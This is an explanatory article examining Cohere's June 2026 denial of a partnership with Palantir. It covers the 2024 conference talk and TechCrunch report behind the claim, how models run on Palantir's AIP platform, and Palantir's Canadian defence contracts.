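# Cohere's June 2026 denial of a partnership with Palantir

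## What did Cohere deny, and who are the two companies?

Cohere, a Toronto company that builds artificial intelligence for businesses and governments, denied that it had a partnership with Palantir, an American firm that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, government agencies and corporations. Cohere told BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, that it neither sells to Palantir nor partners with it, and that a short trial involving the two companies in 2024 had produced no result. BetaKit published the denial on 4 June 2026.

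Cohere was responding to a December 2024 report by the American site TechCrunch, which had resurfaced on social media as Canadian journalists were looking into Palantir's contracts with the Department of National Defence (DND). Almost all public information about the denial comes from the BetaKit article, and Cohere is the source for nearly everything in it about the two companies' dealings.

### Cohere

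Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019. Its main product is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to read and write from large amounts of text. Cohere has no consumer chatbot. According to BetaKit's spring profile, *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026), Cohere sells a family of LLMs called Command and a workplace product called North, which uses them for office tasks such as filing expenses and summarizing contracts. The Government of Canada (2025) also listed search engines among Cohere's specialties when it announced funding for the company.

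Most people who use an LLM send their text over the internet to computers that the model's maker controls. Cohere's main business is private deployment, in which the customer runs the model on its own computers or private cloud and keeps its data there. Gomez, the chief executive, told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that the customer receives the model and the software needed to run it, and installs both in its own data centre, which may have no internet connection. Cohere then has no remote access and cannot cut off the service. Cohere's website lists the usual settings as "On-prem or isolated VPCs", meaning the customer's own premises or a virtual private cloud, which is a walled-off part of a cloud provider's machines. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in its profile *Cohere* that about 85% of Cohere's revenue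 comes from private deployments.

This way of selling is relevant to any denial Cohere makes. The company knows who it has signed contracts with, but according to Gomez, it cannot see the data that passes through a model once the customer has it.

Cohere also works through partners. A partner here means a company with a standing agreement to sell, integrate or promote another's product, while a customer pays to use it. A company can be both. BetaKit calls Bell Canada, the telecommunications group, a key partner and customer of Cohere. Bell signed a strategic partnership with Cohere in July 2025 and nine weeks later was rolling out North to its own managers. The German business-software company SAP offers North on its own cloud service, and Fujitsu built a Japanese-language model on Cohere's platform. Such arrangements bring Cohere's technology to organisations that are already another company's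 customers, roughly as a Palantir partnership would have done.

Cohere was growing quickly in 2026, so any figure for its size depends on the date. Its last funding round before the denial valued it at about US$7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Investors in that round included the chipmaker Nvidia and the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada. Sacra estimates Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, at US$62 million at the end of 2024 and US$240 million in 2025. Public figures for its staff are old. Datamation's *Canadian AI Startup Cohere Hits $7B Valuation* reports that the workforce doubled from 250 to 500 during 2024.

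On 29 October 2026, almost five months after the denial, Cohere announced the first part of a new funding round. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company hopes to raise up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion) at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. The Government of Canada is one of the new investors. Cohere would not disclose how much investors had already committed, though its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first part included "most of it". The company also said that it had 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier. That implies only about 15 the year before, so the count can hardly include every small developer who pays for occasional use online.

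Cohere is based in Toronto. In April 2026 it announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a smaller German AI company, and the two signed the agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). They plan to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. At the time of the October round, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Cohere would keep its headquarters in Canada. Cohere uses its nationality as a selling point. It markets "sovereign AI", broadly AI that a country or organisation controls itself, and Frosst told BetaKit that "the Canadian flag is a good brand these days".

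### Palantir

Palantir is headquartered in Miami and sells to governments and companies, including the US military. Its software brings together data an organisation already holds, so that staff can find connections across records that used to sit in separate systems. The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, says Palantir is not itself a surveillance company, though many people believe it is. Its customers may well use those connections for surveillance.

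Three of Palantir's products come up repeatedly in the dispute. Foundry is the general platform for joining and analysing an organisation's data. Gotham does similar work for military, intelligence and police users, and is the product at issue in the larger of the DND contracts. The Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, connects LLMs to a customer's data and workflows, so that an employee can, for example, ask a question in ordinary language and get an answer drawn from the organisation's records.

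Palantir relies on models built by others for AIP. In March 2026 the US government was in open conflict with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over the limits Anthropic wanted on military and surveillance uses. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said at the time that "our products are integrated with Anthropic" and would probably work with other LLMs in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports an interview in which the chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, confirmed that the company was still working with Anthropic in November. A company that makes LLMs for businesses is therefore a natural supplier or partner for Palantir, which made the claim about Cohere easy to believe but is not evidence that it was true.

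Palantir is much larger than Cohere. In 2024, the year of the trial with Cohere, Palantir had revenue of about US$2.9 billion, more than forty times Sacra's estimate of Cohere's recurring revenue at the end of that year.

Palantir is also much more controversial than Cohere. BetaKit calls it "notorious" and cites an app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to pick out neighbourhoods for deportation raids, and an AI system that US forces have reportedly used in strikes on Iran. Karp has rejected some of the suspicion. In an interview about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, covered in Fortune's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’* (2026), he denied that the Pentagon had planned to use AI for domestic surveillance. He did not address Palantir's immigration work in that answer.

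### The denial

Claims that the two companies were partners circulated well before BetaKit covered the story. In a 12 May opinion piece, *Cohere and Palantir's AI Partnership Raises Surveillance Concerns in Canada*, Fournier (2026) assumed the partnership existed and linked Cohere to an alleged "digital control grid" for monitoring citizens. The piece shows what some people were saying that month, but it is not evidence of an agreement.

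In the last week of May, several social media posts by people BetaKit does not identify mentioned the connection. Frosst replied publicly, insisting that the companies had no commercial relationship; BetaKit paraphrases the reply without quoting it. On Tuesday 2 June, Cohere confirmed to BetaKit that it does not sell to Palantir or partner with it. Cohere spokesperson Kyle Lastovica also emailed the site a statement, which opens by welcoming the chance to settle the matter "once and for all". BetaKit published its article on 4 June.

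The statement contains five separate claims:

- Palantir is not a customer of Cohere.
- Palantir is not a partner of Cohere.
- Cohere took part in a "short-term pilot arranged at the request of a prospective customer".
- The pilot "did not move forward" and "generated no revenue".
- The pilot ended shortly after it began, in 2024.

The first two are in the present tense and describe June 2026, so Lastovica's account of the past rests on the other three. Denying that Palantir is a customer rules out sales by Cohere to Palantir, but does not by itself rule out Cohere buying Palantir's software. Frosst's phrase is wider and would exclude that too, if BetaKit paraphrased it faithfully. Companies use "partner" for anything from a joint sales agreement to a logo on a web page, and the passages that BetaKit quotes don't define it. If the word has its ordinary business meaning, a standing agreement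 to sell, integrate or promote a product, the denial is clear enough.

A pilot is a limited trial before any purchase. It may be unpaid and may end without a contract, so a company can run one and still truthfully say it never had a customer. This fits Lastovica's description, in which Cohere began the trial, earned nothing from it, and did not go on to the next stage.

Lastovica did not name the "prospective customer" that asked for the trial. It was probably a third organisation that was considering buying Cohere's models and wanted to try them with Palantir software it already used. That would fit the TechCrunch report, which concerned a Palantir customer, and Palantir may then have done little more than host the test. Read strictly, though, the phrase could describe Palantir itself, which would mean that Palantir was considering the purchase.

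The dates are also imprecise. Lastovica wrote that the story went back "nearly two years", but the TechCrunch article was about eighteen months old. BetaKit's paraphrase puts the pilot "several years ago", which is a loose description of 2024. Neither slip changes the substance, but Lastovica didn't say which month the trial started or ended, so it is unclear how long "shortly" was, or whether the pilot was already over when TechCrunch published in December 2024.

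Shorter versions of the denial tend to be broader than Lastovica's wording. BetaKit's headline has Cohere saying that it is "not working with" Palantir, and the line beneath it refers to "no relationship." The company's quoted statement, "Palantir is not a customer or partner," is narrower. Cohere also doesn't claim in the quoted passages that the 2024 pilot was the companies' only contact, although a reader could easily get that impression.

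Cohere's denial of a current partnership is easier to check than its account of the pilot. A named spokesperson made the denial in writing, for publication, and Palantir could easily contradict it if it were false. There is no public sign that Palantir has done so. As for the pilot, the prospective customer is anonymous, neither company has released a document about it, and Cohere had an obvious interest in making it sound small. It may well have been small, but nobody else involved has confirmed that.

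### Unanswered questions

BetaKit asked Palantir for comment before publishing. It also sent Cohere a follow-up email asking why the pilot did not move forward and how Cohere chooses the companies it works with.

The pilot may have ended because the model performed poorly, because the prospective customer lost interest or ran out of budget, or because one of the suppliers did not want the association. Lastovica's statement is compatible with all of these reasons. It does not support the idea that Cohere turned Palantir away on principle, and Cohere has not claimed that it did.

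The denial describes Cohere's position in June 2026 and contains no promise about the future, so it doesn't answer the broader question of how Cohere chooses its business relationships. Cohere could sign an agreement with Palantir next year without making anything Lastovica wrote untrue. BetaKit noted in the same article that Cohere already has contracts with foreign defence firms, so military work itself is evidently not the obstacle.

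In late August 2026, the article still included no reply from Palantir and no answer to the two questions for Cohere. As of early December, neither company is known to have made a later statement on the subject. Cohere named some of its customers when it announced its funding round in October. The names Dina reports include Bell Canada, Fujitsu, PwC and two large Canadian banks, but not Palantir. This is consistent with the denial but adds little support for it, since Cohere named only a handful of its 300 customers.

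## Where did the report of a partnership come from, and does it contradict the denial?

The claim that Cohere and Palantir were partners comes from a talk that a Cohere engineer gave at a Palantir conference in November 2024. Palantir posted a video of the talk, TechCrunch reported on the video that December, and most people who repeated the claim over the next eighteen months seem to have relied on TechCrunch's report. The report and the denial are largely compatible, because TechCrunch described work in 2024 and Cohere described its position in June 2026. The accounts of how much work the two companies did together in 2024 are harder to reconcile. The video might settle that, but it is no longer available.

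### The talk and the TechCrunch report

Palantir held its first developer conference, DevCon, on 13 and 14 November 2024. According to Palantir (2024), 150 software builders and technical leaders from companies and governments attended and could try products still in testing. One of these was compute modules, a feature for running a customer's or another company's software, including AI models, inside Palantir's platform, so a developer of AI models was a natural guest.

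Sobowale (2025) gives the fullest description of the talk in *Cohere Is Canada’s Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?*, an article for the Canadian magazine The Walrus. Sobowale writes that a speaker from Cohere explained how the company builds tailored AI models for organisations that use Palantir, without naming any of them.

BetaKit, summarizing TechCrunch, wrote that the video reportedly showed "a Cohere engineer discussing deployments of Cohere's AI with a Palantir customer". This could mean that the engineer was describing work done for a customer or that he was talking to one, but the first reading fits a conference talk better. BetaKit doesn't name the event, but the speaker, year and subject match Sobowale's account, so this is very probably the same talk. However, BetaKit mentions one Palantir customer, while Sobowale mentions several.

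A Cohere engineer spoke at Palantir's own event, and Palantir published the video. This is good evidence that the companies had worked together in some way, so TechCrunch was not just repeating a rumour. But the talk is much weaker evidence of a partnership in the usual business sense. Neither description mentions a contract, a price or a start date. Speakers at such conferences also tend to present work at its most promising stage, and an engineer may not know what the two companies have signed.

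BetaKit reports that the video is unavailable, but not who took it down, when, or why. Companies remove old conference recordings for many mundane reasons, so the removal is not a sign that either company had something to hide. Without the video, readers have to rely on other people's paraphrases to learn whether the engineer spoke of one customer or several, and of finished work or plans.

### How the claim spread

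The Logic, a Canadian business news site, picked up the story two months after TechCrunch published it. In *Cohere has a plan to win the AI race*, Hemmadi (2025) wrote that TechCrunch had reported Cohere "is partnering with Palantir". BetaKit later summarized the same report as a claim that Cohere was working with Palantir to deploy its models. The difference is small, but "partnering" is easier to take as a formal agreement.

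The Logic was more careful in the body of its next article on the subject, published in June 2025. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal*, wrote that Palantir had "reportedly made Cohere's models available to its customers". The summary at the top of the article stated without qualification that Cohere had "recently partnered with two major software suppliers to the U.S. Defense Department". The article names two companies that fit this description, Palantir and Second Front Systems, which helps software vendors meet Defense Department requirements.

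Cohere had itself announced the Second Front deal a week earlier, but for the Palantir partnership Hemmadi offered only the word "reportedly". This helps Cohere's case a little. The company was trying to win American public-sector business at the time and was willing to publicize a deal with one Pentagon supplier, yet it is not known to have announced anything similar about Palantir.

Hemmadi's June wording also described the arrangement differently. If Palantir was making Cohere's models available to its customers generally, it was acting as a sales channel, which is close to what "partner" ordinarily means. An engineer building something for one organisation that happens to use Palantir is much less like a partnership.

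Two more articles appeared in November 2025. In *Say Hi to Tech Bro Carney*, an opinion piece for the Canadian site The Tyee, Holcroft (2025) referred to Cohere's "reported connection" to Palantir. In the next sentence Holcroft dropped the qualifier and described Cohere's models as being deployed to Palantir customers, "possibly including U.S. defence and intelligence agencies". Palantir does have such agencies as customers, but Holcroft offered no evidence that any of them used Cohere's models. Two weeks later Sobowale wrote simply that "Cohere has a relationship with Palantir".

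☆ Yσɠƚԋσʂ ☆'s post on the discussion site Lemmy, *Canadian government partners with a company using Palantir*, links to a TechCrunch article and to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), a news release about an agreement to explore using Cohere's technology in the public service. As others describe it, the TechCrunch article reported that Palantir's customers were using Cohere's models. The post's title reversed this by calling Cohere a user of Palantir's software, which none of the articles had reported.

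By May 2026 Fournier was treating the partnership as settled and basing an argument about mass surveillance on it. He publishes a free Substack newsletter, according to Reletter's directory entry *Dan Fournier's Inconvenient Truths*. Feed text on an aggregator dates his post to 12 May, about two weeks before the social media posts that prompted Cohere's reply. Fournier may have helped to revive the story, but there is no way to trace those posts back to him.

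Of these writers, only Sobowale added details that might count as evidence, namely the custom models and the unnamed clients. Sobowale does not say whether those details came from the video or from TechCrunch. If Sobowale watched the video, there are two independent accounts of the talk; otherwise there is one. The other writers repeated the claim, sometimes more confidently, without producing a document, a named customer or a second witness. The number of outlets that mentioned a partnership is therefore a poor guide to how well the claim was supported.

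The denial did have some effect on the wording. Three weeks after BetaKit published the denial, *Carney Is Selling Off Canada’s Publicly Owned Tech Gem. Why?* (Holcroft, 2026) described the tie as a "reported but disputed relationship".

### What Frosst said in February 2025

Cohere's critics have also relied on an interview that co-founder Nick Frosst gave The Logic for its February 2025 profile. Hemmadi mentions the TechCrunch report, then writes that Frosst "said he is unfamiliar with that work", but that he was comfortable with any customer using Cohere's models within its terms of use. Hemmadi published nothing else on the subject, and paraphrased Frosst's answer without including the question.

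Frosst neither confirmed nor denied the tie. He may not have known about it. Cohere had more than 400 employees by then, and a co-founder could easily miss a small trial, especially one that had already ended. Or he may have known something and preferred not to discuss it. Hemmadi's sentence is consistent with both.

Frosst's remark about customers is more informative, though it is about customers in general. It suggests that he would not have turned Palantir away because of its reputation, but it does not show that Palantir, or anyone using Palantir's software, was a customer.

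Sobowale changed the meaning of Frosst's first remark when retelling it. In Hemmadi's article, "that work" comes straight after a sentence about Cohere partnering with Palantir, so Frosst was most likely saying that he didn't know about the joint project. In Sobowale's version, he is unfamiliar with Palantir's work in general. Sobowale also presents the remark as a comment on "the relationship", which assumes a relationship that Frosst had avoided confirming. Sobowale then concludes that neither Palantir's roots nor its current activity seems to bother Cohere's leadership. Frosst's comfort with any customer who follows the terms gives that conclusion some support, but his unfamiliarity with the work does not.

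Hemmadi's own June article repeated Frosst's comment about customers, which showed that he had no objection to military clients, but left out his claim that he didn't know about the Palantir work.

Frosst was much firmer in 2026, when he insisted publicly that the companies had no commercial relationship. He could have learned the details in the meantime, so the two positions are consistent. Still, the 2025 interview was an obvious opportunity to say that the work had been a brief trial or was over. Cohere's head of communications, Josh Gartner, supplied a fundraising figure for the same article, so the company's press office was evidently in touch with Hemmadi too. None of the four articles published in 2025 (two in The Logic and one each in The Tyee and The Walrus) includes a denial from Cohere.

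Cohere's silence was not an admission that the claim was true, since companies leave many wrong or outdated claims uncorrected. The claim may have seemed harmless, or even useful, to a company looking for American government customers. But if the partnership never existed, Cohere let the claim circulate for about a year and a half before correcting it, which caused some of the later confusion.

### Comparing the accounts

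Cohere spokesperson Kyle Lastovica's account, in brief, is that Cohere took part in one short, unpaid pilot in 2024 at a prospective customer's request. It differs from the earlier accounts as follows:

| Point | Earlier accounts | Cohere in June 2026 | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | One (BetaKit) or several (Sobowale) | One prospective customer | One: yes. Several: only if there was more than the pilot, or the engineer was describing a general offer |
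| Trial or service | "Deployments" (BetaKit); custom models for customers (Sobowale) | A short pilot | A trial deployment: yes. A continuing service: only if it was separate from the pilot |
| Timing | TechCrunch reported joint work in December 2024 | The pilot began in 2024 and ended soon after | Yes, if the pilot was still running or TechCrunch's information was slightly out of date |
| Payment | No mention | No revenue | Yes |
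| Partnership | Cohere "is partnering" with Palantir (Hemmadi, citing TechCrunch) | Palantir is not a partner | Yes, if "partnering" meant working together on a trial, or if a partnership had since ended |
| Tie in November 2025 | Cohere "has a relationship" with Palantir (Sobowale) | The pilot was long over | Only if some other tie existed |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "customer". The organisation in the video was a customer of Palantir, while Lastovica's "prospective customer" was probably a potential customer of Cohere, and one organisation can be both. If they were the same organisation, BetaKit's description of the video and Lastovica's description of the pilot refer to the same event, and both could be honest.

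The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. In software it means installing a program and running it where someone will use it, which a customer has to do for a trial as well as after a purchase. An engineer could therefore truthfully describe a deployment that never earned their employer any money. None of the earlier accounts mentions payment, so there is less disagreement about revenue than there seems to be.

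A failed trial would be odd to present at a conference, so the work was probably either still running or recent enough to look promising when the engineer spoke in mid-November. If it was still running and ended before the new year, it ended within about seven weeks of the conference, around the time TechCrunch published its report. That is possible, and it would mean the report was accurate, or very nearly so, when it came out. But Lastovica's sentence places only the start of the pilot in 2024, and "shortly after" could extend into early 2025.

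It is also possible that the pilot had finished before the conference and the engineer made it sound current. Lastovica's "nearly two years" is slight evidence for this, because the TechCrunch report was only eighteen months old. If Lastovica was thinking of the pilot, the phrase would point to around the summer of 2024. More likely, Lastovica was just counting loosely.

The report and the denial are hardest to reconcile on the number of customers. If the engineer told the audience that Cohere was already building custom models for several Palantir customers, then Cohere's work in 2024 went beyond one abandoned pilot. But he may only have been explaining what Cohere could do for such customers, since companies at trade events often describe a service before many people have bought it. Sobowale may also have presented one example as a general practice. Without the video there is no good way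 to choose between these explanations. BetaKit's singular "customer" favours Cohere's account, but only weakly, because BetaKit was summarizing TechCrunch's summary of the video.

Even the plural would not make Lastovica's quoted words false, since they do not rule out other work or mention the engineer, the video or the conference. BetaKit, in its own words, presents the pilot as Cohere's explanation of the TechCrunch report. Lastovica very likely meant that, but it leaves open whether the pilot accounts for everything the engineer described.

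Sobowale wrote in November 2025 that Cohere "has" a relationship with Palantir, and that present tense is the hardest detail to reconcile with Cohere's account. The pilot had ended months earlier, probably about a year earlier, so if it was the companies' only connection, Sobowale was wrong. Sobowale's only stated evidence was the talk from a year earlier and Frosst's remark, and neither shows that any work was still going on. Cohere's account is more believable on this point, though Cohere has published nothing to support it.

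## How can an AI model run on Palantir's software, and does that make its developer a partner?

A model can reach users of Palantir's software in three ways. Palantir can supply it from a list of models it supports, customers can connect their own account with an outside provider, or customers can run the model inside the platform themselves. The developer needs no agreement with Palantir in the last two cases, and a model can even be on Palantir's list without its developer having an agreement.

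A Cohere model could therefore have run on Palantir's software for a Palantir customer without the two companies being partners. The table compares the three arrangements as they stood in late 2026.

| | Palantir supplies the model | The customer connects an outside provider | The customer hosts the model in a compute module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Customer with Palantir; Palantir with the model's host, which may not be its developer | Customer with Palantir and, separately, with the provider | Customer with Palantir and, separately, with the developer, unless the model is free to download |
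| Payment | Customer pays Palantir | Customer pays the provider for the model | Customer pays the developer for any licence, and Palantir for computing |
| Where the data goes | To the model's host, which is sometimes Palantir | To the provider | To the module, which can be on the customer's own network |
| What the developer can see | Nothing, according to Palantir | Depends on who hosts the model and on the customer's contract | Nothing, unless the customer shares it |

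### Models supplied by Palantir

The company that develops a model is often not the one that delivers it. According to Palantir's *Model Catalog*, OpenAI's models can come through Microsoft's Azure cloud and Anthropic's through Amazon Web Services. Palantir also runs some models on its own systems, including Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. Palantir may therefore have a contract with a cloud company but not with the developer.

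The customer arranges everything through Palantir. Palantir's *Enable AIP features* describes how the customer's administrator accepts the terms for each family of models in a settings panel. Some customers also had to accept an addendum to their Palantir contract before using one of Anthropic's models, according to *Support for Claude 3 Sonnet LLM now available*, a notice on Palantir's forum.

Palantir charges for these models in compute-seconds, its billing unit for processing. It counts the tokens (short pieces of text) that go into and out of the model, then converts them to compute-seconds at a rate that matches the provider's price. Under the rates in a late 2025 version of Palantir's *AIP compute usage*, sending a 24-token sentence to OpenAI's GPT-4o in North America used about 0.1 compute-seconds. Palantir secures capacity from the providers and sometimes pays for it monthly in advance,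 according to its *LLM capacity management for AIP*.

AIP sends the user's prompt, along with any company records it adds, to whoever hosts the model. In *AIP security and privacy*, Palantir promises that outside hosts do not keep prompts or answers or use them for training, and that the hosts' staff cannot read them. Palantir bases this on technical and contractual guarantees from the hosts, but outsiders cannot check what the contracts contain.

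### Models from an outside provider

A customer may already pay for a model elsewhere, or want one that Palantir doesn't offer. Palantir generally recommends the models it offers. Its *Bring your own model to AIP* advises customers to register another model only for legal or compliance reasons, or if they have one that is fine-tuned (trained further, often on an organisation's own material) or otherwise unusual. The tailored models in Sobowale's account of the Cohere engineer's talk fit that last case well.

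Palantir's *Models backed by REST API sources* describes how a customer's administrator connects a model to Palantir's software. The administrator enters the web address of the provider's service and the login details for the customer's account, then allows Palantir's software to send data there. Next, the administrator registers the model, declares what it can do and limits how many requests it may receive. Users can then choose it from a menu in several of Palantir's applications.

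The provider bills the customer directly, and Palantir adds no platform fee. The provider's contract with the customer determines how long the provider may keep prompts and who may read them, because Palantir's promises about outside hosts apply only to services that Palantir arranges. If a customer connected Cohere's own online service in this way, Palantir would send the text to Cohere, which would process it on computers it controls, but Palantir would take no part in the sale.

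Some of Palantir's built-in assistants don't work with models that customers bring themselves, only with those Palantir supplies, because the company tests these features and cannot guarantee their quality with an unfamiliar model. A developer that wanted its models to work throughout AIP would therefore have a reason to seek an agreement with Palantir.

### Models in a compute module

The third way is closest to Cohere's main business, private deployment. The customer can run a compute module on its own hardware and keep the whole system off the internet. Palantir's *Self-host models with AIP* still labels this use of compute modules "Beta", meaning that the feature may change. It works as follows:

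1. The developer or the customer packages the model. The package, called a container image, holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and an inference server, the program that runs the model and answers requests.
2. The customer uploads the image to a repository on its Palantir platform. If the network has no internet connection, someone first has to bring the file in by another means.
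3. The customer creates a compute module from the image. It assigns processors, memory and graphics chips (GPUs) to the module, and keeps at least one copy running.
4. The customer's administrator registers the module as a model. The administrator sets its request limits, chooses who may use it and can restrict the data it may receive.
5. A user selects the model and asks a question. The application adds any records it needs, and AIP sends the resulting prompt to the inference server.
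6. The model generates an answer, and the server returns it to the application, which shows it to the user or uses it in the next step of a task.

The server must accept requests in the format of one of the providers that AIP supports. If it uses another format, the customer can put a small program in front of it that translates the requests, according to Palantir's *Models backed by compute modules*. In *Federation layer, Self-hosting of LLMs & Routing*, a discussion on Palantir's forum, a user describes running a fairly small model this way in a container. The weights were inside the container image, so the model took five to ten minutes to load each time it started.

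Cohere would license its model to the customer, much as it does in any other private deployment. Palantir charges for the computing. Palantir's *Compute module usage and pricing* gives this formula for the GPU part of the bill:

GPU compute-seconds = GPUs per copy × number of copies × usage rate × seconds running

By default, Palantir counts each second on an Nvidia H100, a powerful GPU, as 4.7 compute-seconds, so one copy of a model running on one H100 uses 4.7 × 3,600 = 16,920 GPU compute-seconds an hour, even if it receives no queries. Palantir also charges for ordinary processors and memory, and large customers may have negotiated other rates. Palantir could therefore earn money from a free trial of a model while the developer earned none.

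If a compute module runs on an isolated network, the developer sees only what the customer chooses to pass on, such as an error report. But a compute module can also forward requests to an outside provider, so using one does not prove that the customer's data stayed on its own network.

Palantir's current documentation cannot show how the 2024 pilot worked. The company introduced its current method of registering models in March 2026, and compute modules were still in testing when the Cohere engineer spoke in November 2024. Palantir's *Register an LLM using function interfaces* describes an older method that also let customers use models on their own premises or in their own cloud. The pilot may have used an early compute module, a connection to a model outside the platform, or something built specifically for the pilot.

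### Is Cohere on Palantir's list?

Cohere does not appear in the November 2026 version of Palantir's *Supported LLMs*. The list includes models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, and from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai.

No copy of the 2024 list is known. The closest substitute is a version of Palantir's capacity guide that dates from about spring 2025, judging by the models in it. Its table has no Cohere model either. The table still lists GPT-3.5 and several other old models, so Palantir evidently didn't drop models quickly, and a Cohere model offered in late 2024 would probably still have been there. However, the table is incomplete, since it omits Llama and Mixtral, which the same guide says Palantir hosts. The late 2025 price table in Palantir's usage guide also has no Cohere model.

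These three documents are fairly good evidence that Palantir was not offering Cohere's models to its customers as a standard product in 2025 or 2026. If it had been, the models should have appeared in at least one of them. Hemmadi's June 2025 article said Palantir had reportedly made Cohere's models available to its customers, and the documents count against reading this to mean customers in general.

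The list covers only models that Palantir supplies, so it doesn't rule out that some customers use Cohere models they connected or hosted themselves. A model's absence also doesn't mean that Palantir rejected it. According to a reply written for Palantir in the forum discussion *Why doesn't AIP support the newer LLM models?*, the company vets models before supporting them, which can delay their arrival.

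Being on the list would not prove a partnership either. Palantir offers DeepSeek's model through Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from many developers, so Palantir may have no contract with DeepSeek. Constantin reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said Palantir itself does not use DeepSeek but lets commercial customers choose their models.

### An invented example

Suppose Norval Pumps, an invented manufacturer in Ontario, keeps its maintenance records in Palantir's Foundry software, which runs in Norval's own data centre. Norval wants its technicians to be able to ask questions about old repairs, but its lawyers won't let the records leave the building. It asks Cohere for a trial.

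Cohere agrees to a free four-week trial and gives Norval a packaged model with a licence that expires when the trial ends. Norval's staff load the model into a compute module on their company's own servers, and a Cohere engineer helps them with the settings. When the connection fails, a Palantir engineer fixes it under Norval's existing support contract.

A technician then asks why a pump keeps leaking. The application finds the pump's last three repair reports, and AIP sends them to the Cohere model with the question. The model writes a short answer that points to a worn seal. Neither Cohere nor Palantir receives a copy of the reports.

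Cohere and Palantir have signed no agreement with each other, although all three firms have worked on this pilot and the two engineers may have spent several afternoons on the phone. Norval has a contract with Palantir, which charges it for computing, and a free trial licence from Cohere.

If Norval ends the trial because the answers are disappointing, Cohere can truthfully describe it in the terms Lastovica used for the 2024 pilot and deny that Palantir was a customer or partner. The Cohere engineer could also truthfully tell a conference about deploying a model with a Palantir customer. If Norval is pleased and buys a full licence, it becomes Cohere's customer, but Cohere's relationship with Palantir does not change.

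A standing agreement between Cohere and Palantir would turn the arrangement into a partnership. They might agree, for example, that:

- Palantir will resell Cohere's models, or add them to its list under a contract with Cohere;
- the two companies will maintain a connection between their products for future customers;
- each will promote the other's products, perhaps for a share of the revenue.

Some cases would be harder to classify. The two companies might sign a confidentiality agreement, or a short contract that covers only Norval's trial. Most people would not call that a partnership, though a salesperson might. The example makes Cohere's account plausible, but the real 2024 pilot could have involved a direct agreement with Palantir that has since ended.

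### Anthropic's partnership with Palantir

In November 2024, the same month as the Cohere engineer's talk, Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership, also involving AWS, to give US intelligence and defence agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Anthropic supplied the models and Palantir made them available in AIP. Palantir also provided a hosting environment, supported by AWS, with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which the US Defense Department requires for cloud systems that handle secret data.

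Senior staff from all three companies gave statements. Sankar called Palantir the "first industry partner to bring Claude models to classified environments". Even this announcement did not give a price, duration or revenue split.

Palantir's commercial customers were already using Claude by then. Sankar gave the example of an American insurer that had used AIP and Claude to automate much of its underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price), cutting the process from two weeks to three hours. Claude's presence in AIP therefore did not depend on the agreement, which extended an existing commercial offering to classified government work.

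By late 2026 the partnership had lost its most prominent user, the Pentagon, which stopped using Anthropic's products after their dispute over military AI. Claude had been part of Maven, a Palantir system that the Pentagon uses. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports an October television interview in which Sankar said that the replacement was complete and had caused no operational problems. According to Sankar, the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

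Palantir kept working with Anthropic. Constantin reports that Sankar said in a later interview his company had been "stuck in the middle" of the dispute and had since done a lot of work to help customers switch models safely. Palantir still listed many Claude models in November, some directly from Anthropic and others through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Sankar's remarks do not show whether the 2024 agreement is formally still in force, or whether intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon still use Claude under it.

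Cohere and Palantir are not known to have announced anything comparable. Companies sometimes keep partnerships quiet, particularly in defence, but there would probably be some public evidence of an agreement to sell Cohere's models to Palantir's customers in general.

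## Why was Palantir in dispute in Canada in the spring of 2026?

In late May 2026 the Toronto Star revealed that the Department of National Defence (DND) had signed a contract with Palantir the year before without announcing it. A few days later the Investigative Journalism Foundation (IJF), a Canadian news organisation, reported that an older contract had tripled in value. Palantir already had many critics for its work for US immigration enforcement and the US military, and for the politics of its chief executive, Alex Karp. The purchases were also awkward for the government because Prime Minister Mark Carney had promised to buy less from American technology companies. Any Canadian company described as Palantir's partner that week could expect criticism too.

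### DND's contracts with Palantir

Palantir opened an office in Ottawa in 2013, but in 2017 the Department of National Defence (DND) told CBC that it had never bought or used the company's software. In its first known contract with Palantir, dated 28 March 2019, DND bought a one-year licence for $997,434 so that the Canadian Special Operations Forces Command, which handles counter-terrorism and hostage situations, could assess the Gotham platform. Hemmadi (2019) first reported the contract that June, in *Controversial data-mining firm Palantir signs million-dollar deal with defence department*. DND did not let other companies bid, and told Hemmadi that few companies anywhere had developed this type of software. The Government of Canada's *Contract Details* gives "exclusive rights" as the reason, and notes that the contract was missing from an earlier public disclosure.

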